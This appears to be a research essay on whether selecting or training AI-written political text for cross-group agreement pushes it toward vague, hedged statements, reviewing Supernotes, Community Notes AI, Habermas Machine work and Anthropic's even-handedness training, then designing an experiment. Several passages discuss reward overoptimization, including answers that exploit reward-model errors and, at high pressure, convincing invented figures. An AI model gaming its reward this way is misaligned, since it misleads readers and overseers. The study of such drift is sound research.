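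Later criticism has mostly been about what these systems optimize for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two such arguments. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's account of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of optimization target and aggregation method assumes a particular purpose for deliberation. Neither argument depends on the statements being vague.

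*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that optimizing for the endorsement of much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

Whether group size has this effect depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of strongly objecting to a claim. The chance that nobody objects is 77% in a group of five but below 1% in a group of 100, so scoring by the minimum rating would nearly always penalize the claim in the larger group. The Schulze method could keep it, because about 95 people would outvote about five.

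The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten and merging their statements in three stages. This keeps each group small, but detail can be lost at every stage. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* mentions another possibility, prompting the system to highlight where people disagree. That seems a better safeguard, because disputed claims can then stay in the text, marked as disputed.

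### Supernotes and the simulated jury

Supernotes used the most drafts of the three systems. De and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a misleading post and various subsets of the notes people had written about it, and had it draft 100 combined notes. A simulated jury then scored each draft.

The jurors are a random sample of real Community Notes raters. For each juror, a neural network trained on past ratings uses the post, the draft, and the juror's leniency and viewpoint to estimate the probabilities that the juror would rate the draft helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system draws one rating per juror at random according to those probabilities, then calculates the draft's bridging score from these ratings.

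The random draw matters because if the system used each juror's most likely rating instead, a draft that every juror had a 55% chance of liking would look unanimously popular. An inoffensive draft could then tie with an excellent one. De and colleagues found that this shortcut inflated scores, with an average error of 0.16 compared with 0.09 for random draws.

The jury was fairly good at predicting which human-written note on a post would score highest. It was right 76% of the time when a post had two notes, but only 49% when it had more than three. Choosing among 100 similar drafts is presumably much harder, so some drafts probably won because of the jury's mistakes.

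De and colleagues tested Supernotes only on posts where the winning draft had a predicted score above 0.4, roughly the level at which X displays a note. When 42 people rated those drafts, the average score was 0.32. Selecting on an imperfect prediction tends to produce this kind of shortfall and may explain it here, though paid survey participants may also rate differently from X's volunteers. The drafts still did better than the best existing notes, which scored 0.24.

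The participants, evenly split between left and right, preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They also rated Supernotes higher for providing important context and for addressing all the key claims in the post. If selecting for agreement made notes vaguer, we would expect lower ratings on both. But a Supernote could draw on several notes, while the existing note was a single one that hadn't yet received enough support to appear on X.

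A smaller follow-up with 20 participants isolated the effect of selection by comparing Supernotes with randomly chosen drafts. Participants preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time, or 59.1% when both drafts were based on the same source notes, though the margin of error for the second figure reached down to 50%. So selection may have improved the wording, and it probably also helped by picking better notes to merge. This comparison could have shown a loss of content, but De and colleagues report only which note people found more helpful, not ratings of context or coverage.

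Several features of the system helped keep the notes from losing content. The prompt called for the main points of the existing notes, with sources and no new facts, so every draft started from claims people had already made. Filters removed drafts that were argumentative or speculative, or that contained broken links or links that weren't in the source notes. The 280-character limit, which excluded links, left little room for padding.

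No filter required a minimum amount of information, though, so a vague summary could have passed. The test also left out posts where the jury liked none of the drafts, and these may have been the most divisive.

In the printed example, the post celebrates President Biden's promise to cancel medical debt. One existing note says that he lacks the authority and couldn't keep the promise, another that he isn't going to do it, and a third that his administration plans to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote keeps the point about authority and the plan for credit reports, with a source for each, and drops the predictions. Like the matched pairs discussed earlier, it follows a correction that Biden's supporters might dislike with a fact they would probably welcome.

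*Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a cruder safeguard in a system that writes several statements to represent different parts of a group. The system has a minimum statement length "to ensure that meaningful statements get added", and its prompt includes a request for a very high level of detail. The designers evidently thought that statements with little content might otherwise be selected. A minimum length excludes slogans, but a long sentence saying that the issue is complex would still meet it.

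### Training on community feedback

All these systems pick from finished drafts. CN Grok, one of the two models in X's AI note writer, comes closest to the training loop that Li and colleagues proposed. Miller and colleagues report that its extra training used information about what people had previously found helpful and aimed to improve its research, judgment and presentation.

They don't describe the reward or say whether it predicts ratings from people with different viewpoints. If the training used notes' final status, it would still be partly based on agreement, because that status depends on the bridging score.

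The system's filters also add selection, and one of them is another specially trained model that predicts whether a note will be rated helpful. Across the four main feeds of posts, the system submitted notes for only about 19% of the posts for which it had drafted one. Keeping the top 19% of drafts on a single score would give a KL divergence of 1.66, about the same as picking the best of 13. But much of this filtering probably rejects unsuitable posts rather than particular wordings, so the selection pressure on the text is lower.

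At least one filter favours content directly. When the system revises a note, this filter gives credit for additions that introduce new claims, improve the sources or strengthen the argument, and for cuts that make the note more concise or correct.

X may already have the data for a partial test. The other writing model, Grok 4.20, is a commercial model that uses a longer prompt instead of special training. On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit a note from each model if both notes passed the filters. Miller and colleagues don't compare the content of these paired notes.

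Outside researchers would find it harder to study such training, because X bars them from using its API or content to train foundation models. No developer appears to have published a similar training run for political answers.

### Agreement between reward models, and even-handedness by rule

Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, trained a small language model on "consensus" preferences, meaning those shared by two reward models. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 10,000 open-ended prompts, and Yin and Shi kept the roughly 6,000 pairs for which both reward models preferred the same answer. This model scored 52.2% on one chat benchmark, compared with 48.2% and 49.3% for two models that were each trained on all the pairs using one reward model's choices. On a second benchmark, it scored slightly below one of those models and clearly below the other.

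Neither reward model represented a political group and the benchmarks weren't about political disputes, so the results aren't direct evidence about drift. But the method suggests a different way to use opposed raters. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning raters replaced the two reward models, and adding a claim to an answer pleased one group but annoyed the other. The groups would disagree about which version was better, so the pair would be dropped from the training data. The model would learn nothing about the claim, whereas a reward based on the minimum of the two groups' ratings would train it to leave the claim out.

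Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for political even-handedness. The reward depends on how closely an answer matches written character traits, not on whether opposed groups approve of it. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. An empty answer would satisfy that trait, but other traits include providing objective information and explaining different perspectives.

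Anthropic then tested several models on 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposing political sides, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. These are some of the results:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing perspectives | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

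The least even-handed model refused most often, so treating both sides alike doesn't require refusing. But the measure of opposing perspectives counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as well as counterarguments, so hedging alone could raise the score. Two equally thin replies might also pass as even-handed, although the grader was supposed to look for helpful ones. Anthropic doesn't report scores from before and after the character training, so the effect of that training on any of these measures is unknown.

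### More drafts, but no count of claims

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, come closest to showing what happens as optimization pressure grows. They had the language model Gemma 2 9B write consensus statements from questions and opinions in the Habermas Machine's dataset, and selected the best of up to 50 drafts.

Blair and Larson scored these statements using a language model instead of human ratings. To estimate how well a statement suited someone, they prompted the model with that person's opinion and calculated the statement's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are under the model. Perplexity is e^(−L), where L is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity indicates a better fit. The statement's score is its perplexity for the worst-matched person, which is a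 version of the minimum rule.

| Drafts (n) | Worst perplexity according to Gemma | Worst perplexity according to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

The winners appear to have been chosen using Gemma's perplexities, so those are the proxy, and Llama 3.1 8B's perplexities are a separate check. By n = 20, the proxy had improved by 63% and the check by 39%. Neither improved after that. The slight rises in perplexity at n = 50 are probably noise, because each figure averages only 15 runs. This looks like the early part of an overoptimization curve, before the check clearly worsens.

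Perplexity is a doubtful measure of agreement, however, because it favours predictable text by design. If every token in a 20-token statement has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Replacing one token with an employment figure that has a probability of 0.001 raises it to 2.7. The figure would therefore lower the reward even if everyone in the group welcomed it.

Some of the printed statements, from a related experiment with Llama as the writer, show both problems. Beam search, which builds a statement one token at a time and keeps the few most promising versions at each step, had the best scores, but a good score didn't require everyone's agreement. When the question was whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, beam search produced a statement that we are not, although two of the five participants had said that we are.

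On whether it is okay to use animals for food, the beam search statement says that it is generally acceptable if people treat the animals well and consider the environment. That statement contains no checkable claims, while the original Habermas Machine's contains about five, including that people can live healthily without meat but usually need supplements. The original Habermas Machine also had by far the worst score on this question. Low-content drift would produce the same pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure for agreement, because different models wrote the two statements and the Habermas Machine's is nearly a copy of one participant's opinion.

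Blair and Larson also suggest that optimization might produce hedging when a system chooses one token at a time. If every specific continuation displeases somebody, the safest choice is a noncommittal one. Searching further ahead could turn up a controversial opening that becomes acceptable once the rest of the sentence qualifies it. This supports premise 4, because a good answer may exist but be hard to reach in small steps. They didn't test the idea by measuring hedges. In the printed example, their lookahead method, which considered four tokens at a time, still produced a description of the state of democracy as "complex and multifaceted".

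The evidence doesn't show how claim density changes as optimization pressure increases while the generator, questions and reward stay the same. Blair and Larson's runs must have produced statements that could be used to measure this, ranging from a single draft to the best of 50. But the paper reports only how well the statements suited the participants, measured by perplexity and, for some numbers of drafts, by an AI judge's rankings.

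## Experiments that would settle the question

No other study appears to have published a measurement of how claim density or hedging changes with n or KL divergence when opposed groups determine the reward. The closest work is the training run in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. For each political topic, an AI model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A judge model then placed the trained model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the midpoint earned the highest reward. According to the paper, this reward on its own pushes a model toward hedging, refusals and both-sides framing, so the researchers multiplied it by a helpfulness score that is low for fence-sitting. Their main results cover only the combined training, which raised both balance and helpfulness, so it remains unclear how much hedging the balance reward alone would cause.

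When the same researchers used a system prompt to ask Claude Opus 4.7 to be even-handed, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The drop in helpfulness doesn't necessarily mean the answers became vaguer. Many of the test requests were for one side's case, such as an argument that gun control is good, so an answer could lose helpfulness by adding the other side's case.

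A first experiment could repeat this training without the helpfulness score. It would take little compute, since the original run needed only about 1,000 prompts and a 14-billion-parameter model. Researchers would only have to save checkpoints and count the claims and hedges in each one's answers. However, the experiment would test balance as rated by an AI judge, which may differ from what people on each side approve of.

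### Reanalysing existing systems and ratings

The missing curve relating claim count to agreement would be easiest to measure with the Supernotes system, because De and colleagues released their code. Researchers could regenerate the 100 drafts for each post, count the claims in each draft, and compare the counts with the simulated jury's scores.

One set of 100 drafts is enough to calculate the result for every n up to 100. Rank the drafts from 1 (lowest score) to 100 (highest). In a random batch of n, the draft with rank j wins with probability

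C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(100, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At n = 10, the top draft wins 10% of the time and the runner-up 9.1%. Weighting each draft's claim density by its probability of winning gives the expected density at that n, without drawing any more drafts.

The drafts summarize different subsets of the existing notes, so a draft may make more claims just because its source notes did. The fairest comparison is between drafts from the same subset. The sample should also include posts where no draft reached the 0.4 threshold, which the original test left out. A second run should drop the 280-character limit.

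A more direct test would be to make one draft vaguer, for instance by replacing "17 million workers" with "many workers", and then score both versions. The jury's input is 512 numbers that summarize each note's meaning, and these may barely change when a figure is removed. If so, the jury couldn't score the version with the figure higher, even if real raters valued the figure.

PARETO could show what claims do to real approval on each side. Stray and colleagues released all 1,600 answers with their ratings, and already have a regression that accounts for the issue, the tone of the question and the rater's demographics. Someone would need to add features of the text:

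approval = question + writer + β₁ × claims for the rater's side + β₂ × claims for the other side + β₃ × neutral claims + β₄ × evasive hedges + β₅ × warranted hedges + β₆ × words

The "question" and "writer" terms adjust separately for each question and each type of answer. In the earlier additive model, β₁ estimates v + b, β₂ estimates v − c and β₃ estimates v, so β₃ − β₂ estimates c. The regression holds length fixed, so it compares each claim with filler of the same length.

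The data might be precise enough. Each answer has about nine readers per side, so if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, an answer's average approval on one side has a standard error of about 0.1. If the number of claims in similar answers has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimated effect of a claim is 0.1 / √1,600, or 0.0025, and the regression could detect an effect of about 0.007 per claim. In practice it would be somewhat less precise, and it would fail if most answers contain hardly any claims, as the printed example on birthright citizenship suggests. The first step is therefore to count the claims.

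PARETO can also test whether claim density measures vagueness. It has over 2,400 comments from readers who strongly disliked an answer. If the answers they called generic or vague have as many claims per 100 words as the rest, readers must mean something other than low claim density by those words.

A regression like this can't prove that the number of claims affects approval, since a writer who includes more facts may also write better. Community Notes data allow a tighter comparison, because many raters judged two notes on the same post. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on a post. The two ratings differed in 29% of them, and Li and Bakker used these roughly 6,400 cases to test whether raters preferred the AI note. The same analysis would test whether raters prefer the note with more claims if it replaced authorship with the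 difference in claims and added length, links and hedges as variables.

The analysis should also record which side each note reflects badly on. A left-leaning rater may welcome a detailed correction of a conservative politician but resent an equally detailed correction of a liberal one. Averaging the ratings for both kinds of note would hide the drawback described in premise 1.

X could also compare its specially trained writing model with the general one by submitting notes from both on a random 10% of posts. According to Miller and colleagues, the system submitted notes on about 37,600 posts from its four main feeds in four weeks, so a test of that length might produce up to about 3,800 pairs. If the specially trained model's notes made fewer claims per 100 words, that would be the first sign of drift toward vagueness in a deployed system. The result would be ambiguous, because the models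 also have different prompts and every note has to pass the same filters. Miller and colleagues plan a forum for comparing AI writing techniques directly, where X could run a cleaner test.

### The main experiment

None of these reanalyses varies the reward and the pressure while keeping everything else the same. The proposed experiment would use 900 questions in three equal groups:

- Questions of values, such as PARETO's, where each side has good arguments.
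- Factual questions on which the evidence clearly favors one side's view, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. Half should have answers unwelcome to the left and half to the right.
- Political questions with undisputed answers, such as how Congress changes the federal minimum wage.

The two sides should approve of the same answers to the undisputed questions. If claim density falls on those questions too, disagreement can't be the main cause of the drop.

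A language model would write 1,024 drafts for each question, and reward models would predict each side's approval of every draft. Researchers would then select from the same drafts using four different rewards: one group's approval alone, the mean of the two groups' approval, the minimum of the two, and the bridging score. Simulated raters would supply the ratings for the bridging score, as Li and colleagues proposed.

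*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, computed two of these measures on the same statements: the lowest agreement among demographic groups and the Community Notes parameters. It kept statements that did well on either, so it didn't test which measure was better. According to the paper, when there are many groups, the minimum can reject a good statement because of one wrong prediction about one subgroup. The experiment should therefore use only the two sides of each issue.

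For best-of-n, researchers would vary the optimization pressure by using n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, which gives a KL divergence of at most 5.93 at n = 1,024. They would also train a model on each reward with reinforcement learning, save a checkpoint at the divergence that matches each n, and continue training until the divergence reaches perhaps 50. Since equal divergence doesn't mean equal pressure, they should also compare the two methods at equal predicted reward.

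Another arm would use the minimum with shuffled group labels. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups, keeping each person's ratings together, and then train new reward models. The formula and amount of data would stay the same, but the two groups would no longer disagree systematically.

The shuffled arm is necessary because the minimum can favor empty answers even without disagreement. The lower of two independent, equally noisy predictions is on average 0.56 standard deviations below their mean. Suppose the full answer Q really gets 60% from both random groups and the empty answer R gets 58%, and that predictions have a standard deviation of 3 points for Q and 0.5 for R. The average minimum is then 58.3% for Q and 57.7% for R, so Q's lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.6. Drift with shuffled labels comes from noise or shared tastes, so any extra drift with the real labels comes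 from disagreement. The bridging score has no labels, so its control would shuffle viewpoints among the simulated raters instead.

The experiment also needs a case where drift is certain, to show that the measurements would detect it. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward that combined correct scores for following instructions with a spurious bonus for hedged language, and the trained model hedged excessively. Adding a small bonus for hedging to the mean would create such a case. The paper's remedy, treating nearly equal scores as ties, would be worth testing in an extra arm. If a two-point gap between Q and R counted as a tie, a small error could no longer make R win, and the system could choose the tied answer with more claims.

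A cheaper pilot could come first. Khalaf and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on the preferences of one fixed gold reward model, so they could look up the "true" reward of any answer. For each side, a pilot could fit a large model to that side's PARETO ratings, treat it as the gold standard, and train smaller models to imitate it. This would show whether the smaller models' errors in imitating it favor empty answers, but not which answers people actually prefer.

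### What to measure

The main outcome is claim density, reported alongside the total number of claims, answer length and the number of refusals. Fact-checkers should judge whether each claim in a sample is true and relevant to the question.

A word list alone isn't enough to measure hedging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a lexicon of hedging expressions, with estimates from several language models of how confident each one sounds. A researcher could use those estimates to give strong hedges more weight than mild ones. *ClaimDiff-RL* also counts disjunctions, phrases such as "X or Y" that avoid committing to either, and tries to exclude ordinary uses of "or". A political example would be the claim that a policy "may raise or lower employment". Human coders who don't know which reward produced an answer would then mark each hedge as warranted or evasive.

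Raters from each side who supplied no ratings for the reward models would say whether they approve of the selected answers. A short quiz could test what they learned, for example what each side of the minimum wage debate expects to happen to jobs and whether anyone has estimated the size of the effect.

These raters should also see what PARETO lacked, a deliberately empty answer to each question, about as long as the others. The empty answer also separates reward-model error from real taste:

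predicted lead of the empty answer = real lead + difference in prediction errors

A reward model gave answer R 61% when its true score was 58%. Answer Q had 60%, so R was predicted to lead by 1 point when it actually trailed by 2, an error of 3 points. With fresh ratings of both answers, researchers could calculate this error for every kind of question.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Claim density as pressure rises | Real approval on the less satisfied side | Most telling result |
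|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | Falls | Rises less than predicted, or falls | Reward models overrate the empty answer |
| Readers welcome vagueness | Falls | Rises as predicted | The empty answer really does beat full ones |
| Drift on lopsided facts only | Falls on those questions under the minimum | Rises on those questions | Shuffling the labels removes the fall |
| No drift | Stays level or rises | Rises | The planted hedging bonus still shows up |
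| Persuasion | Stays level or rises | Rises | Fewer claims are true |
| False balance | Stays level or rises on lopsided facts | Rises on those questions | Readers misjudge which side the evidence favors |

The most useful follow-up would add several thousand ratings of vague and substantive answers to the reward models' training data and run the selection again. The drift toward vagueness should shrink if prediction errors cause it, and stay the same or get worse if readers welcome vague answers.

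The additive model predicts drift on lopsided facts that offend one side more than they inform it, because the minimum rule then drops a lone claim that the mean rule may keep. The two rules should therefore choose different answers on those questions and similar ones on questions of values. If both rules make answers vaguer on all three kinds of question, the cause is probably a general bias toward vagueness in the reward models, like the one Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

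False balance is the hardest problem to detect. An answer on climate change could give one true claim for each side and remain as dense and accurate as before, yet leave readers thinking that scientists are evenly split. Only the quiz or an expert's judgment of the whole answer would reveal this.

Several explanations could be true at once. Reward-model errors might dominate at low optimization pressure and persuasion at high pressure, once the optimizer finds drafts with convincing but invented figures. Measuring the whole curve is therefore more informative than comparing its two ends.

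### How many questions and raters

Suppose researchers want to detect a change of 0.5 claims per 100 words between unselected and selected answers to the same questions. If the standard deviation of the paired differences is 3, the number of questions they need is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 0.5² ≈ 282.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it exists. A standard deviation of 3 is a plausible guess. If drafts answering the same question have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier normal-curve example, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and counting errors would add a little more.

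| Aim | Questions of each type |
|---|---|
| Detect a change of 0.5 for one reward and one question type | 282 |
| The same, correcting for 12 tests (four rewards, three question types) | 494 |
| Detect a difference of 0.5 between the changes on two question types | 564 |
| Detect a change of 1.3 | 42 |

The predicted fall in the normal-curve example was about 1.3 at n = 1,000, so a small study could detect drift of that size under strong pressure. The 300 questions per type proposed here would be enough for one planned comparison but not for all the planned comparisons. Researchers could improve precision with little extra effort by using the average of many unselected drafts as the baseline instead of a single draft. That would reduce the standard deviation to about 2.1 and the number of questions needed from 282 to about 140.

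With 282 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.35 claims per 100 words on either side of the estimate. If the estimated change were zero, the experiment could rule out a fall larger than that, but not a smaller one.

Approval takes more readings to measure because individual ratings vary so much. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.02 between two conditions, roughly the gap between Q and R, takes about 3,500 readings per side in each condition. The thirteen conditions would be the four rewards and the shuffled control, each at n = 16 and n = 1,024, plus unselected, balanced and empty answers. That comes to about 92,000 readings, three times as many as in PARETO, with all three types of question pooled.

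Stray and colleagues paid $3 for a survey with four readings. At that rate, payments to participants would total about $69,000. They had to raise the payment from $2.25 to recruit enough conservatives, so finding raters on both sides may be harder than the total suggests.

### What could go wrong

The software that counts claims may make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than others. It might split a long hedged sentence into several claims or miss a claim inside a qualification, and the counts would then change with style even if the content didn't. To check for this, people should recount the claims in a few hundred answers from each condition. Measuring hedging needs even more care, because the human raters in Liang and colleagues' study barely agreed on what counts as weasel words. If trained coders can't agree on which hedges are evasive, the experiment should report claim density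 and not try to separate evasive hedges from others.

The approval results should come from people, though simulated raters are nearly free and could help with pilots. Stray and colleagues suggest building simulated raters from PARETO and checking them against its human ratings. But PARETO's answers came from models that nobody had optimized for this reward, and the main experiment would produce answers unlike them. A simulated rater could pass the check and still be badly wrong about the top draft out of 1,024. If the simulated raters also shared a language model with the reward, they would probably rate the same empty answers highly.

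The way researchers collect ratings could create the effect they are looking for. If the fuller answer in each pair is usually also the longer one, a reward model may learn from length when it appears to learn from content. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports a useful check, a comparison of hedge words in preferred and rejected answers. In its medical training set, the averages were 5.76 and 5.85, so a model could learn little from hedges alone. Raters should see pairs in which the fuller answer is shorter as often as it is longer. Researchers shouldn't balance hedges between preferred and rejected answers after collecting the ratings, because a real preference for hedging is part of what they want to measure.

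Most available models have already been trained on human approval, so their answers may have become somewhat vaguer before the experiment begins. A flat curve could then mean that the answers were already as vague as the reward would make them. Repeating the best-of-n part with a model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences would test this.

All the answers from a reinforcement learning checkpoint come from a single training run, and another run with the same reward might produce a model that answers differently. Adding more questions can't solve this problem, so each reward needs several runs. Three runs for each of the four rewards and the shuffled control would make 15, which is still a small number for judging how much runs vary.

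People will also dispute which questions have lopsided evidence, and a list drawn up by one side would undermine the result. Researchers could ask experts with opposing politics to classify the questions, use only the questions they classify the same way, and publish the list before generating any answers.
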